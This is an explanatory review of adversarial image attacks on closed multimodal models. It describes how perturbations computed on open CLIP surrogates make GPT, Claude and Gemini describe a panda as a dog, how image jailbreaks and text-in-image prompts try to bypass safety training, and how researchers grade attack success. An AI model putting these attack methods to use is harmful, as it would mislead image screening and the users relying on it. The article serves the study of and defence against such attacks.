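# Adversarial images that make closed multimodal models see chosen content

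## How multimodal models read pictures and how altered pictures mislead them

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and researchers often call them vision-language models. Slight, deliberate changes to a picture's pixels can badly mislead these models, as they can earlier image classifiers. The picture still looks much the same to a person, but the model describes things that are not in it.

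GPT, Claude and Gemini are also closed models. Outsiders can query them but cannot see their weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) or the values they compute on the way to an answer. An attacker therefore has to develop an altered picture on an openly available model and hope that it misleads the closed one too. Since 2025, researchers have often made closed models misreport pictures this way, but they have had much less success with pictures meant to make a model comply with harmful requests.

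### From pixels to an answer

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue, that normally run from 0 to 255. A typical multimodal model begins by cutting the grid into square patches. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches p pixels on a side, has (H/p) × (W/p) patches (*Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens*, 2026). In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, giving 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. They doubled the side to 448 pixels, for 1,024 patches, before testing the models on questions about images, because reading text and charts takes finer detail.

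The model's vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and revises each list based on all the others, so a patch of black fur can end up with different numbers on a panda than on a cat. Researchers call such a list an embedding, whether it represents a patch, a whole image or a text. The projector, often a small neural network, then converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the last step, in which the model also turns the user's instruction into embeddings, combines them with the picture's embeddings in a single sequence, and uses the language model to generate an answer from that sequence.

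The language model gets all its information about the picture through the encoder and the projector, and never receives the pixels. If the encoder's numbers for a panda are close to its usual numbers for a dog, no later part of the model can check them against the original picture.

Not every model has these three parts. Most still use a vision encoder pretrained for another purpose, but Brown and colleagues point to Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose encoder was trained from scratch with the rest of the model, and to "encoder-free" models that feed patches almost directly into the language model. In their experiments with equal total computation, a jointly trained encoder did as well as a pretrained one, while encoder-free models did worse on questions about images. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, also found encoder-free models behind at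 every scale they measured. They extrapolate that such models will catch up once trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for a recent flagship model. If they are right, separate encoders may become less common. That would matter for the attacks, which exploit similarities between how the victim model encodes images and how publicly available encoders do. However, Chen and colleagues found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoding when there is no separate encoder.

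Little is known about which of these designs the closed models use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave OpenAI and Google no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes components and architecture. Anthropic scored above zero in that category, but this does not mean it has published how Claude encodes images.

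### How distance comes to track meaning

The most important encoders for this subject are those of the CLIP family, which are openly available and serve as the vision encoder in many multimodal models (*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, 2026). Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, each of which turns its input into a single embedding.

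The measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In each round of training, the encoders received a batch of N images with their N texts. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N wrong pairings. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each round had more than a billion wrong pairings.

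To match a photograph with its own caption out of 32,768, the image encoder has to pick up whatever captions tend to mention, which is mostly what the picture shows, so nobody has to define "meaning" for it. Two photographs of dogs on beaches tend to have similar captions, so training brings their embeddings closer together even if almost none of their pixels match. There is good evidence that the result is not just an artifact of the training data. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify pictures by embedding the names of the categories and choosing the name closest to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP matched the accuracy of an established classifier, the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

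But CLIP learned the match between distance and meaning from ordinary pictures. Its training did not directly constrain where the encoder places a photograph overlaid with an unnatural pattern of tiny changes.

### Altering a picture on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of pixel changes that someone has computed to change a model's output. If x is the source image (the picture to alter) and δ is the perturbation, the altered picture is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a budget of 16/255 in its main experiments. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each one may move up or down by at most 16 levels, about 6 percent of the range.

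That is a small change for one value, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker can coordinate changes to all of them. In a butterfly photograph that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy analyse, the changes cluster around 15 levels up or down, so the perturbation uses nearly all of the budget. They call the altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals. The budget alone does not guarantee this, because it limits only how far each value moves, and whether a person notices also depends on the picture and on how closely they look.

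An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gets the picture wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model reports the content the attacker chose, usually that of a second picture called the target image. Targeted attacks are harder, and a partial success is easy to mistake for a real one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that when closed models were shown failed images from earlier methods, around a fifth of their responses used vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract". The perturbation had some effect on the model but did not make it report the target content.

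To find a good δ, the attacker needs gradients, which show for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it slightly would bring the model's output closer to the goal. Computing them requires the model's weights, which closed models' developers do not release. The attacker therefore computes the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and then tests the finished picture on the closed model, called the victim. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the ones used to compute it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use "pure transfer" only when the attacker never queries the victim while making the image. They also test a version of their method that does query the victim, to learn which regions of the picture its answers depend on.

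Li and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. The goal of their attack, leaving out the refinements, is to choose δ within the budget so as to maximise the average over the surrogates of

cos( f(x + δ), f(t) )

where f is a surrogate's image encoder and t is the target image. The computation starts from the unaltered picture, takes a small step in the direction the gradients indicate, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Using several surrogates at once favours patterns that work on all of them over patterns that exploit a quirk of one. No language model takes part. The attacker pushes one picture's embedding towards another's and relies on the victim's language model to put the result into words.

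### A panda that three models describe as a dog

In one of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's examples, the source image is a photograph of a panda and the target is a picture of a dog. Before the attack, the surrogates produce clearly different embeddings for the two pictures, since captions for pandas and dogs have little in common. The attack then changes the panda photograph's pixel values in small steps until its embedding is close to that of the dog picture, though a person still sees a panda.

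Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy gave the picture to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5 (labelled GPT-5.5 in some of the neighbouring figures) through their browser interfaces. All three described a dog. Nothing in such a conversation looks suspicious, because the user asks for a description and the model gives a fluent one. The attack did not use the weights of any of the three models. Presumably the way they encode images responds to the pattern much as the open surrogates do, but nobody outside the three companies can check.

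That example was chosen for publication, and others in the same set were less clear. When the source image was a waterbird and the target was scissors, the models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features but did not plainly mention a pair of scissors.

An attack of this kind is a misperception attack: the altered image makes a model report content that the attacker chose.

### Pictures that work on refusals

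An image jailbreak is an image that someone has optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a large study of them on more than 40 open models. They began with a set of harmful prompts, each paired with a response that actually gives the help requested. They then adjusted the image to minimise

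L(image) = − Σ log p(response | prompt, image)

where p is the probability that the model produces the response, and the sum runs over all the prompt–response pairs and all the models under attack. A lower value means that, with this image attached, the harmful answers become more likely. In one of their datasets, AdvBench, every response opens with "Sure", so part of what the image learns to bring about is an agreeable first word.

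This attack is judged by how the model answers a harmful request. For example, a user types a request for dangerous instructions and attaches the optimised image. The attack succeeds if the model gives instructions that would really help, and fails if it refuses. There is no target picture, so the image does not have to resemble anything, and how the model would describe it does not matter. Schaeffer and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score the answers for being both harmful and helpful, since a model that stops refusing but produces nonsense has not done what the attacker wanted. They also wanted each image to be universal, meaning that it should work with many different prompts, including ones not used to make it.

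A misperception attack makes the model misidentify what is in the picture, whereas an image jailbreak gets it to produce output it would normally refuse to produce.

The two attacks differ in whether the model's answer would have been a good one if the picture had really shown what the attacker wanted the model to see. A well-behaved model should answer "This is a dog" when shown a dog, so the altered panda picture produces a wrong answer without involving the model's rules about what it may say. The jailbreak produces instructions for causing serious harm, which would be unacceptable whatever the picture showed.

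The test concerns how the attack works, not how much damage it does. A misperception attack works by changing what the model takes the picture to show, even when the results are harmful, for example when a model that screens images for forbidden content mistakes a violent picture for a harmless one.

The attacks also use different parts of the model. Li and colleagues needed only image encoders, because they aimed to match two embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues also needed the projector and language model, because their attack relied on the probability of a response, which only the language model produces.

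### Writing in the picture

An older and much cruder way to mislead a model with an image is to put words in it, which researchers call a typographic attack. *QuISE* (2026) traces it to work by Goh and colleagues in 2021, who showed that a misleading label could make CLIP classify a picture by the label instead of the object. The effect persists. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26 percent when the images contained misleading text.

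Visible text in an image can mislead a model about what the image shows or give the model instructions. A false label on an object acts as evidence about what the object is, so the result resembles a misperception attack. *QuISE* describes work in which attackers turned harmful requests into pictures of text to get past safety training that covers typed input. It also describes work in which text in the image replaced the user's task with a different one.

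Visible text misleads models by a different mechanism from pixel perturbations. Anyone can read the words, and writing them requires no surrogate model, gradients or perturbation budget. A model that obeys a written command has read the picture correctly, and its error is to give the text too much weight. Misleading labels are closer to the panda example because the error starts in the image encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* traces it to particular components of CLIP's image encoder that respond strongly to written words, and intervening on those components made the models more robust. Even so, success with visible text is poor evidence about pixel perturbations. Developers want models to be able to transcribe writing, so it is unsurprising that the same sign can mislead many models at once.

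### The puzzle about transfer

It is surprising that pixel perturbations made on open models can make closed models misperceive an image, especially because image jailbreaks made in a similar way mostly fail to transfer. Both attacks use gradients from open models to adjust pixels in small steps. Li and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent for misperception on several closed GPT models. The jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues worked on every model they were optimised against, but had little or no effect on most others, even open models with the same vision encoder.

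Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that adversarial images transfer between ordinary image classifiers and that text jailbreaks transfer between language models. Neither images nor jailbreaks, then, seem to be the obstacle on their own, yet images made to jailbreak a model rarely work on models other than those the attacker used to make them. Why do these images fail to transfer, when a perturbation that makes a classifier mistake a panda for a dog also works on models whose internals the attacker has never seen?

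## How researchers decide that a model has seen the chosen content

Researchers who test a thousand altered pictures on a dozen models cannot read every answer themselves, so they usually have another language model grade them. An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how strict that grading is. For one set of GPT-4o's answers, the success rate was 87 percent under a lenient rule and 6 percent under a strict one.

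### Comparing two descriptions

Much of the recent work follows the procedure that Li and colleagues used to evaluate their attack, M-Attack. The victim model describes the altered image and then, separately, the real target image. A judge model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. If the rating is above a fixed threshold, the attack counts as a success on that pair of images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs on which the attack succeeds.

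It makes sense to have the victim describe the target too. Models differ in how much detail they give and which words they prefer, and comparing two descriptions by the same model removes some of that variation. The judge receives only text, so the altered pixels cannot mislead it. But nobody compares the answer with a description of the source image, so the score does not show whether the model still sees the panda in addition to the dog.

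Whether a victim model reports the chosen content can also depend on the prompt. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Describe this image." for every picture, which leaves open what the model mentions. A model might detect traces of a panda and omit them from a short description, but mention them if a user asked directly about a panda. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only descriptions and may not carry over to questions about a picture.

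### Where to set the bar

Researchers have not settled on one threshold for success. Li and colleagues count any rating above 0.3 as a success. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps that threshold for the successor attack, M-Attack-V2. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a rating above 0.5 for O-Attack and credits that threshold to an earlier method, FOA-Attack. Yuan and colleagues also use 0.5 in their main results for FRA-Attack, and they rescored the same answers at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

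Li and colleagues gave the judge a written scale, and Yuan and colleagues used nearly the same one. A rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions are related but not very similar. Descriptions must share a subject to get 0.5 or higher. If the target is a dog on a beach, a description of a cat on a sofa might pass at 0.3 but not at 0.5, since both are pictures of pets but the animals are different.

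| Rating must exceed | Meaning of a rating just above the bar | M-Attack on GPT-4o | FRA-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Related, same general theme | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, details missing or different | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| 0.7 | Same subject, core meaning matches | 39.9% | 26.8% |
| 0.9 | Close to identical in meaning | 5.6% | 3.8% |

Each column covers 1,000 image pairs. The columns differ in attack, victim and target images, so they show the effect of the success threshold but do not rank the attacks. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes about three in ten of M-Attack's successes and about four in ten of FRA-Attack's.

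The judge also appears to have used only a few distinct ratings. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and the rates at 0.6 and 0.7 also match each other. The same pattern holds for all three victim models and both attacks that Li and colleagues scored this way. Raising the threshold by 0.1 can therefore change nothing, or it can turn a quarter of all pairs from successes into failures.

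A threshold of 0.5 seems the most defensible for claiming that a model reported the target's subject, because it is the lowest score that requires the same subject. A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, because two accurate descriptions of one photograph can easily mention different things. The low rates in the last row are therefore weak evidence that the attacks fail.

The choice of threshold matters less for deciding which attack is better. The order of the attacks is nearly the same at all four thresholds, although Yuan and colleagues state that it never changes. One exception is on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where FRA-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 at 0.3 and 0.5 but falls slightly behind at 0.7 and 0.9.

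### Counting keywords

Li and colleagues added a second measure, the keyword matching rate (KMR). They labelled each target image by hand with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake" for a kid eating cake. GPT-4o then looked for each keyword in the victim's description and accepted near-synonyms, such as "chew" for "bite". An answer passes the first level if it contains at least a quarter of the keywords, the second if it contains at least half, and the third if it contains all of them. A picture typically has between one and four keywords, so a quarter amounts to a single match. (It is not quite clear whether exactly half is enough for the second level, since Li and colleagues set the bar at 0.5 but describe it as "over half-matched".)

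The measures can give very different results for the same attack. When M-Attack was tested on GPT-4o with 100 pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the ASR was 95 percent. The share of answers that passed the keyword test was 82 percent at the first level, 54 percent at the second and 13 percent at the third.

The 95 percent figure is based on the threshold of 0.3. It supports the claim that GPT-4o's description nearly always shared at least a general theme with the target, but not the claim that GPT-4o named the target's subject 95 times out of 100.

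In 82 percent of cases, the description contained at least one thing a person had picked out in the target image. This is still a low standard, because "a kid on a swing" would count as a match for the picture of the kid eating cake. Some matches are also coincidences. AttackVLM, an older attack, had an ASR of only 2 percent on GPT-4o but still passed at this level for 7 to 9 percent of pictures. The first two figures also imply that at least 13 of the 95 successful descriptions contained none of the target's keywords.

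The 54 percent figure supports the claim that GPT-4o reported a good part of the target scene in about half the cases, such as two of the three keywords for the cake picture. This figure is the closest to what a reader would probably understand by "the model saw the chosen content".

The 13 percent is the share of answers that covered everything the labeller thought important. The other 87 percent aren't necessarily failures, because a good description of the real target might say "a child at a birthday party" and never mention eating. The fair comparison is with how often GPT-4o's description of the unaltered target contains every keyword, which may be well below 100 percent.

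Yuan and colleagues also report a KMR, but they compute it differently, so the two versions are not interchangeable. GPT-4o extracts up to three nouns from a description of the target, and the test is whether those nouns or their synonyms appear in the description of the altered picture. The keywords therefore never include details that the target's description left out, but they also exclude verbs such as "eating".

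### Answers that are hard to grade

Some answers match neither the source nor the target. The share of vague answers that Li and colleagues found among failed attacks ranged from 6 percent for one older attack on GPT-4o to 76 percent for another on Gemini 2.0. Such answers rightly count as failures in a targeted test, but they are still useless to someone who wants to know what is in the picture. An ASR of 40 percent therefore does not mean that the model described the other 60 percent of pictures correctly.

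Other answers mix the two pictures. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source is a close-up of a camera and the target is a busy street. Most models described traffic and signs, but Seed-2.0 described a composite scene. Li and colleagues instructed the judge to give a high rating when one description only adds information to the other, so an answer like this could count as a full success even though the model had detected something odd.

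The judge can also pass answers when the attack has probably done nothing. Yuan and colleagues tested four older attacks that scored 0 or 1 percent on closed models at the 0.5 threshold. At 0.3, the same attacks scored up to 9 percent, so a few percentage points of any success rate at 0.3 may come from chance resemblance between source and target. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the four attacks counted as successful on 54 to 68 percent of pictures at 0.3, compared with at most 11 percent on any other open model. It seems unlikely that four weak attacks all work on Gemma. More likely, something about Gemma's descriptions, or the way the judge scored them, inflated the ratings.

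Researchers have done some checks on the graders, mostly on the keyword measure. Li and colleagues reviewed 20 percent of the outputs by hand. Zhao and colleagues compared keywords written by people with keywords written by GPT-6 Astra. The two sets gave the same verdict on 87 to 93 percent of individual pictures, depending on the level, and overall rates differed by at most 9 points. This agreement supports the broad results, but a 9-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between attacks.

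Studies also use different models as the judge. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for their main results. A rating of 0.4 from one model may not mean the same as a 0.4 from the other.

### Sampling error and changing models

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments use 100 pairs of pictures. On GPT-6.1 Sol, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 61 of them. If the pairs are a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

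1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 71 percent. That is precise enough to show an improvement over the original M-Attack, which succeeded on 40 of 100. It is not enough to tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol is any easier to mislead than GPT-6 Astra, on which M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60 times.

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error shrinks to about 3 points. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at that size, the rate on GPT-6.1 Sol was 52 percent, and all five models they tested on both sets had lower rates on the larger one. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o also fell, from 95 percent to 87 percent on 1,000 pairs. The smaller samples may contain easier pairs.

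Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues report several results for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, ranging from 58 to 76 percent, under what look like identical settings. If they used the same 100 pairs each time, the choice of pictures cannot explain the spread. They queried the model with its default sampling, so the same picture can get different descriptions, which probably accounts for some of the spread. Yuan and colleagues found variation of only 2 to 3 points when they repeated their attack with different random seeds.

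Results also vary between teams. Yuan and colleagues measured a 23.4 percent success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1 percent. Both used 1,000 pairs, the same three surrogates and the 0.5 threshold, and the gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce. The teams paired the pictures differently, and they may also have tested different versions of the model. Zhao and colleagues warn that success rates may shift because companies update closed models after a test. Outside researchers also can't repeat a measurement once the company has replaced the model.

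### Whether people notice the changes

Papers often call the perturbations "imperceptible". Since a small budget does not guarantee that, Zhao and colleagues ran two studies with human participants.

In the first study, participants saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 untouched, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, participants identified 42 percent of the altered pictures and mislabelled 2 percent of the untouched ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4 percent of the altered pictures and mislabelled 6.9 percent of the untouched ones.

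Zhao and colleagues rightly stress that 58 percent of the altered pictures passed at the larger budget, 16/255, even though participants knew to look for changes. People with no reason to be suspicious would presumably notice fewer. But the false-alarm rate matters just as much. At 16/255, participants flagged altered pictures about 20 times as often as untouched ones, and they were correct about 95 percent of the time when they called a picture perturbed. At 8/255, they flagged altered pictures about four times as often. If the perturbations were imperceptible, they would have flagged both kinds equally often, so "often unnoticed" describes these pictures better than "imperceptible". In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of budgets, the smaller budget also reduced the attack's success on GPT-6.1 Sol from 64 to 51 percent.

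The second study compared four attacks at 16/255. Each of ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. Every picture was altered, but the participants were told that exactly half were, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84 percent of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54 percent from SSA-CWA, 32 percent from M-Attack-V2 and 30 percent from M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 was therefore about as hard to spot as M-Attack and much harder than AnyAttack. But because everyone had to choose half the pictures, the four figures must average 50 percent however visible the changes are, so they don't measure how often people would notice any of the attacks.

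## Experiments that isolate what makes the attacks transfer

Nearly all the attacks since 2025 start from the same objective, which is to maximise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and the target image, averaged over the surrogates, while staying within the perturbation budget. This is easy to optimise because the attacker has the surrogates' weights. Making the altered image work on a closed model is harder, and the methods differ mainly in how they modify the objective to achieve this.

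Researchers run ablations, which remove one part of a method and measure how much success falls. The results suggest that a perturbation transfers when it carries recognisable content from the target that many encoders represent similarly, and fails when it depends on peculiarities of the surrogates. Many of these ablations used only 100 pairs of images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

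The attacks of 2023 and 2024 mostly failed on closed models. AttackVLM (2023) matched whole pictures using CLIP and a related model, BLIP, and showed that matching a target picture's embedding works better than matching a caption's. SSA-CWA (2023) combined several surrogates and had a 22 percent success rate on Google's Bard chatbot. AnyAttack trained a network to generate perturbations, and AdvDiffVLM built the alterations into an image generator. When Li and colleagues tested all four on GPT-4o with the lenient threshold of 0.3, three succeeded on at most 9 percent of pictures. AnyAttack succeeded on 42 percent, but in a larger test its success rate fell from 42 to 8 percent when the threshold rose to 0.5.

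### Matching crops instead of whole pictures

Li and colleagues examined failed perturbations and found that the pixel changes were spread almost uniformly, with no clear trace of the target. In their remedy, M-Attack, the attacker takes a new random crop at each step, covering between half and all of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of a new crop from the target. Any two crops of the picture overlap, so successive steps work partly on the same content, but each crop usually includes something the other leaves out.

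In the panda example, an attacker who always matches whole pictures can end up with a pattern that produces a dog-like embedding only when every pixel is in its exact place. Cropping prevents this because the left two-thirds and the right two-thirds of the picture must each produce a dog-like embedding, at slightly different magnifications.

Li and colleagues compared four versions of the attack, using crops of both pictures, of only the altered picture, of only the target, or of neither. Most attacks failed without crops of the altered picture, while leaving the target whole had only a marginal effect.

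The version without any crops produced the altered pictures that came closest to the target in the surrogates' embedding space, yet it had the lowest success rate on the closed models. Closeness on the surrogates is therefore not enough to make an attack transfer. This version presumably overfitted, gaining its extra closeness from details of the surrogates that the closed models do not share.

Random rotation and shifting, which also move the content around and cut some of it off, gave decent results in place of cropping, but random colour changes did not. Shrinking the crops to 10 to 40 percent of the picture reduced the success rate from 95 to 57 percent on GPT-4o and from 26 percent to zero on Claude 3.5. A likely reason is that such small pieces of a target often don't show its subject, as when a tenth of a beach photograph may contain only sand.

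Li and colleagues also sketch a mathematical argument that matching sets of local regions allows a lower total distance than matching two whole images, and infer that local matching makes perturbations more effective. That inference fits poorly with their experiment, in which the version with the smallest distance transferred worst. The two distances are defined differently, so this isn't a flat contradiction, but the experiment is better evidence.

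M-Attack's other main component is its use of three encoders at once. Replacing them with a single encoder cut success by about 40 percent. Using cropping and the additional encoders together improved the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains.

### Matching parts of pictures

M-Attack compares one global embedding per crop, but an encoder also produces an embedding for each patch, and these carry more information about what is where in the image. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which keeps the global comparison and also uses the patch embeddings to compare parts of the two pictures.

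There are hundreds of patches, many of them nearly redundant, so the attack first sorts each picture's patch embeddings into a few clusters and represents each cluster by its average. It then has to decide which cluster in the altered picture should move towards which cluster in the target. The cost of matching cluster a to cluster b is

C_ab = 1 − cos(X_a, Y_b)

where X_a and Y_b are the two cluster averages. The attack finds the matching with the lowest total cost, a problem known as optimal transport, and then alters the pixels to reduce that cost further.

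Suppose each picture has two clusters, a main object and a background. If matching object to object has a cost of 0.2 and background to background 0.3, the total is 0.5. If matching each object to the other picture's background has costs of 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 1.3, so the attack uses the first arrangement. The real method can also split a cluster between several partners. The cost doesn't depend on position, so the dog doesn't have to appear where the panda was.

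FOA-Attack also adjusts how much weight it gives each surrogate encoder as it runs. An encoder on which the attack is progressing quickly gets less weight, so that the easiest surrogate does not dominate the result.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, complete | 81% | 16% |
| Without the global comparison | 78% | 14% |
| Without the comparison of parts | 76% | 12% |
| Without changing weights | 79% | 13% |
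| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |

These are success rates at the 0.5 threshold on 100 pictures. Removing the comparison of parts lowers success the most on both victim models, as Jia and colleagues expected, but only by five pictures on one and four on the other, so the table is weak evidence about which component matters most. There is much stronger evidence that the full method helps. On 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack raised success on GPT-4o from 60 to 75 percent.

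Part of that gain may come from retrying rather than from matching parts. FOA-Attack starts with three clusters and tries again with five if the attack fails. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 76 of 100 pictures with three clusters only, against 73 for M-Attack, and the second attempt raised this to 81. If "fails" means failing on the victim model, the second attempt would have raised the rate somewhat even if five clusters were no better than three, and the attack would no longer rely purely on transfer.

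Later work has refined the matching. Basic optimal transport has to match every cluster, even one with no counterpart in the other picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) relaxes this requirement for clusters that match poorly. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) drop optimal transport because it takes so much computation. They compare patches in corresponding positions and ignore the 40 percent that are least alike. They also start with a coarse version of the target and add detail in stages, on the theory that fine detail makes the early steps fit patterns specific to the surrogates. In FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues also try to avoid such patterns, by filtering both the features and the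 gradients by frequency.

### Unrelated gradients from overlapping crops

The random crops that made M-Attack work also made it inefficient. Zhao and colleagues kept the target fixed, took two random crops of the altered picture, and compared their gradients on the pixels they shared. Even heavily overlapping crops could give nearly unrelated gradients, with cosine similarity falling below 0.1 once the crops shared less than about 80 percent of their combined area. When the target crops also varied, as they do in M-Attack, the similarity between gradients from one step to the next was close to zero.

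Zhao and colleagues trace this to how these encoders divide a picture into patches. The grid is fixed, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each patch. That alters every patch's embedding and, because the encoder mixes information between patches, the gradients everywhere. ResNet-50, an older kind of network that doesn't divide pictures into patches, gave consistent gradients for overlapping crops.

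M-Attack-V2 computes gradients for several crops at each step and averages them. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient from crop k as

g_k = μ + ξ_k

where μ is the average over all possible crops and ξ_k is the part peculiar to this one. Let σ² be the expected squared length of ξ_k, and ρ̄ the average correlation between the peculiar parts of different crops. The variance of an average over K crops then satisfies

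Var( (1/K) Σ g_k ) ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρ̄σ²

The first term shrinks as K grows, while the second approaches ρ̄σ². With σ² = 1 and ρ̄ = 0.05, a single crop has a variance of 1. Ten crops lower the bound to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and a hundred lower it to about 0.06. The first nine additional crops remove over 85 percent of the variance, and the next ninety remove less than 9 percent of the original variance. This is consistent with M-Attack-V2's use of ten crops.

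The proof assumes, in effect, that the correlation between two peculiar parts is unrelated to their lengths, which need not be true. This makes little practical difference, because if the attacker draws the crops independently, the peculiar parts cancel out on average and the variance is exactly σ²/K.

The same model offers a rough check on the measurements. Suppose μ is weak, with a squared length of 0.025 compared with a σ² of 1, and the crops are independent. The cosine similarity of two single-crop gradients should then be about

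0.025 / (0.025 + 1) ≈ 0.02

and that of two ten-crop averages about

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.1) = 0.2

Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity near zero for M-Attack and around 0.2 for M-Attack-V2. An increase is what one would expect if a weak common direction had already been present but hidden by noise. This evidence is only suggestive, because other changes in M-Attack-V2 probably contributed to the increase.

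Cropping the target causes a different problem, because it moves the goal. If the target is a dog on a beach, one crop may be mostly dog and the next mostly sea. M-Attack-V2 crops the target only slightly and adds a few similar photographs as extra targets, such as other dogs on other beaches. A second theorem gives an upper limit on how far the goal can drift under each approach. If an encoder's embedding moves by at most L times the change in the pixels, then heavy cropping that changes the pixels by α on average can move the goal by up to Lα. For M-Attack-V2, the limit is Lα̃ + d, where α̃ is the much smaller change from mild cropping and d is the distance between the target and the similar photographs. The theorem compares only these limits, so it doesn't prove that the actual drift is smaller.

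Both theorems concern only noise on the surrogates, so the link to transfer on closed models has to come from the ablations. Removing the averaging over crops lowered success from 58 to 44 percent on GPT-6 Luna and from 68 to 57 percent on GPT-6 Astra. Also removing the extra targets lowered the rates to 32 and 49 percent. A third component, which carries gradients over from earlier steps, seemed to add 12 points on GPT-6 Luna and nothing on GPT-6 Astra. The results for GPT-6 Luna vary so much between apparently identical runs that only the loss from removing both main components is clearly larger than that variation.

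Zhao and colleagues also report that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500. Comparing step counts overstates the gain in efficiency, because 100 steps with ten crops each require 1,000 crop gradients, while 500 steps with one crop require 500. Averaging over crops produces a better perturbation but takes more computation.

### Patch size and the choice of encoders

Since the patch grid affects the gradients so strongly, a perturbation computed on one grid might not work on an encoder that uses another. The same picture contains 256 patches if each is 14 pixels wide, but only 49 if each is 32 pixels wide. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of surrogates with the same patch size. One pair were DINOv2 encoders, which learn from pictures without captions.

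| Surrogates | Patch width in pixels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 | 91% | 81% | 5% |

Attacks built on encoders with 32-pixel patches transferred far better to Claude 3.7, while those built on encoders with finer patches transferred better to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. These rates use the 0.3 threshold and 100 pairs of pictures, but the 54-point gap on Claude is much too large to be sampling error. Patch size is the main difference between the first two rows, since the networks in both are of the same general size and each row has one trained by OpenAI and one trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images.

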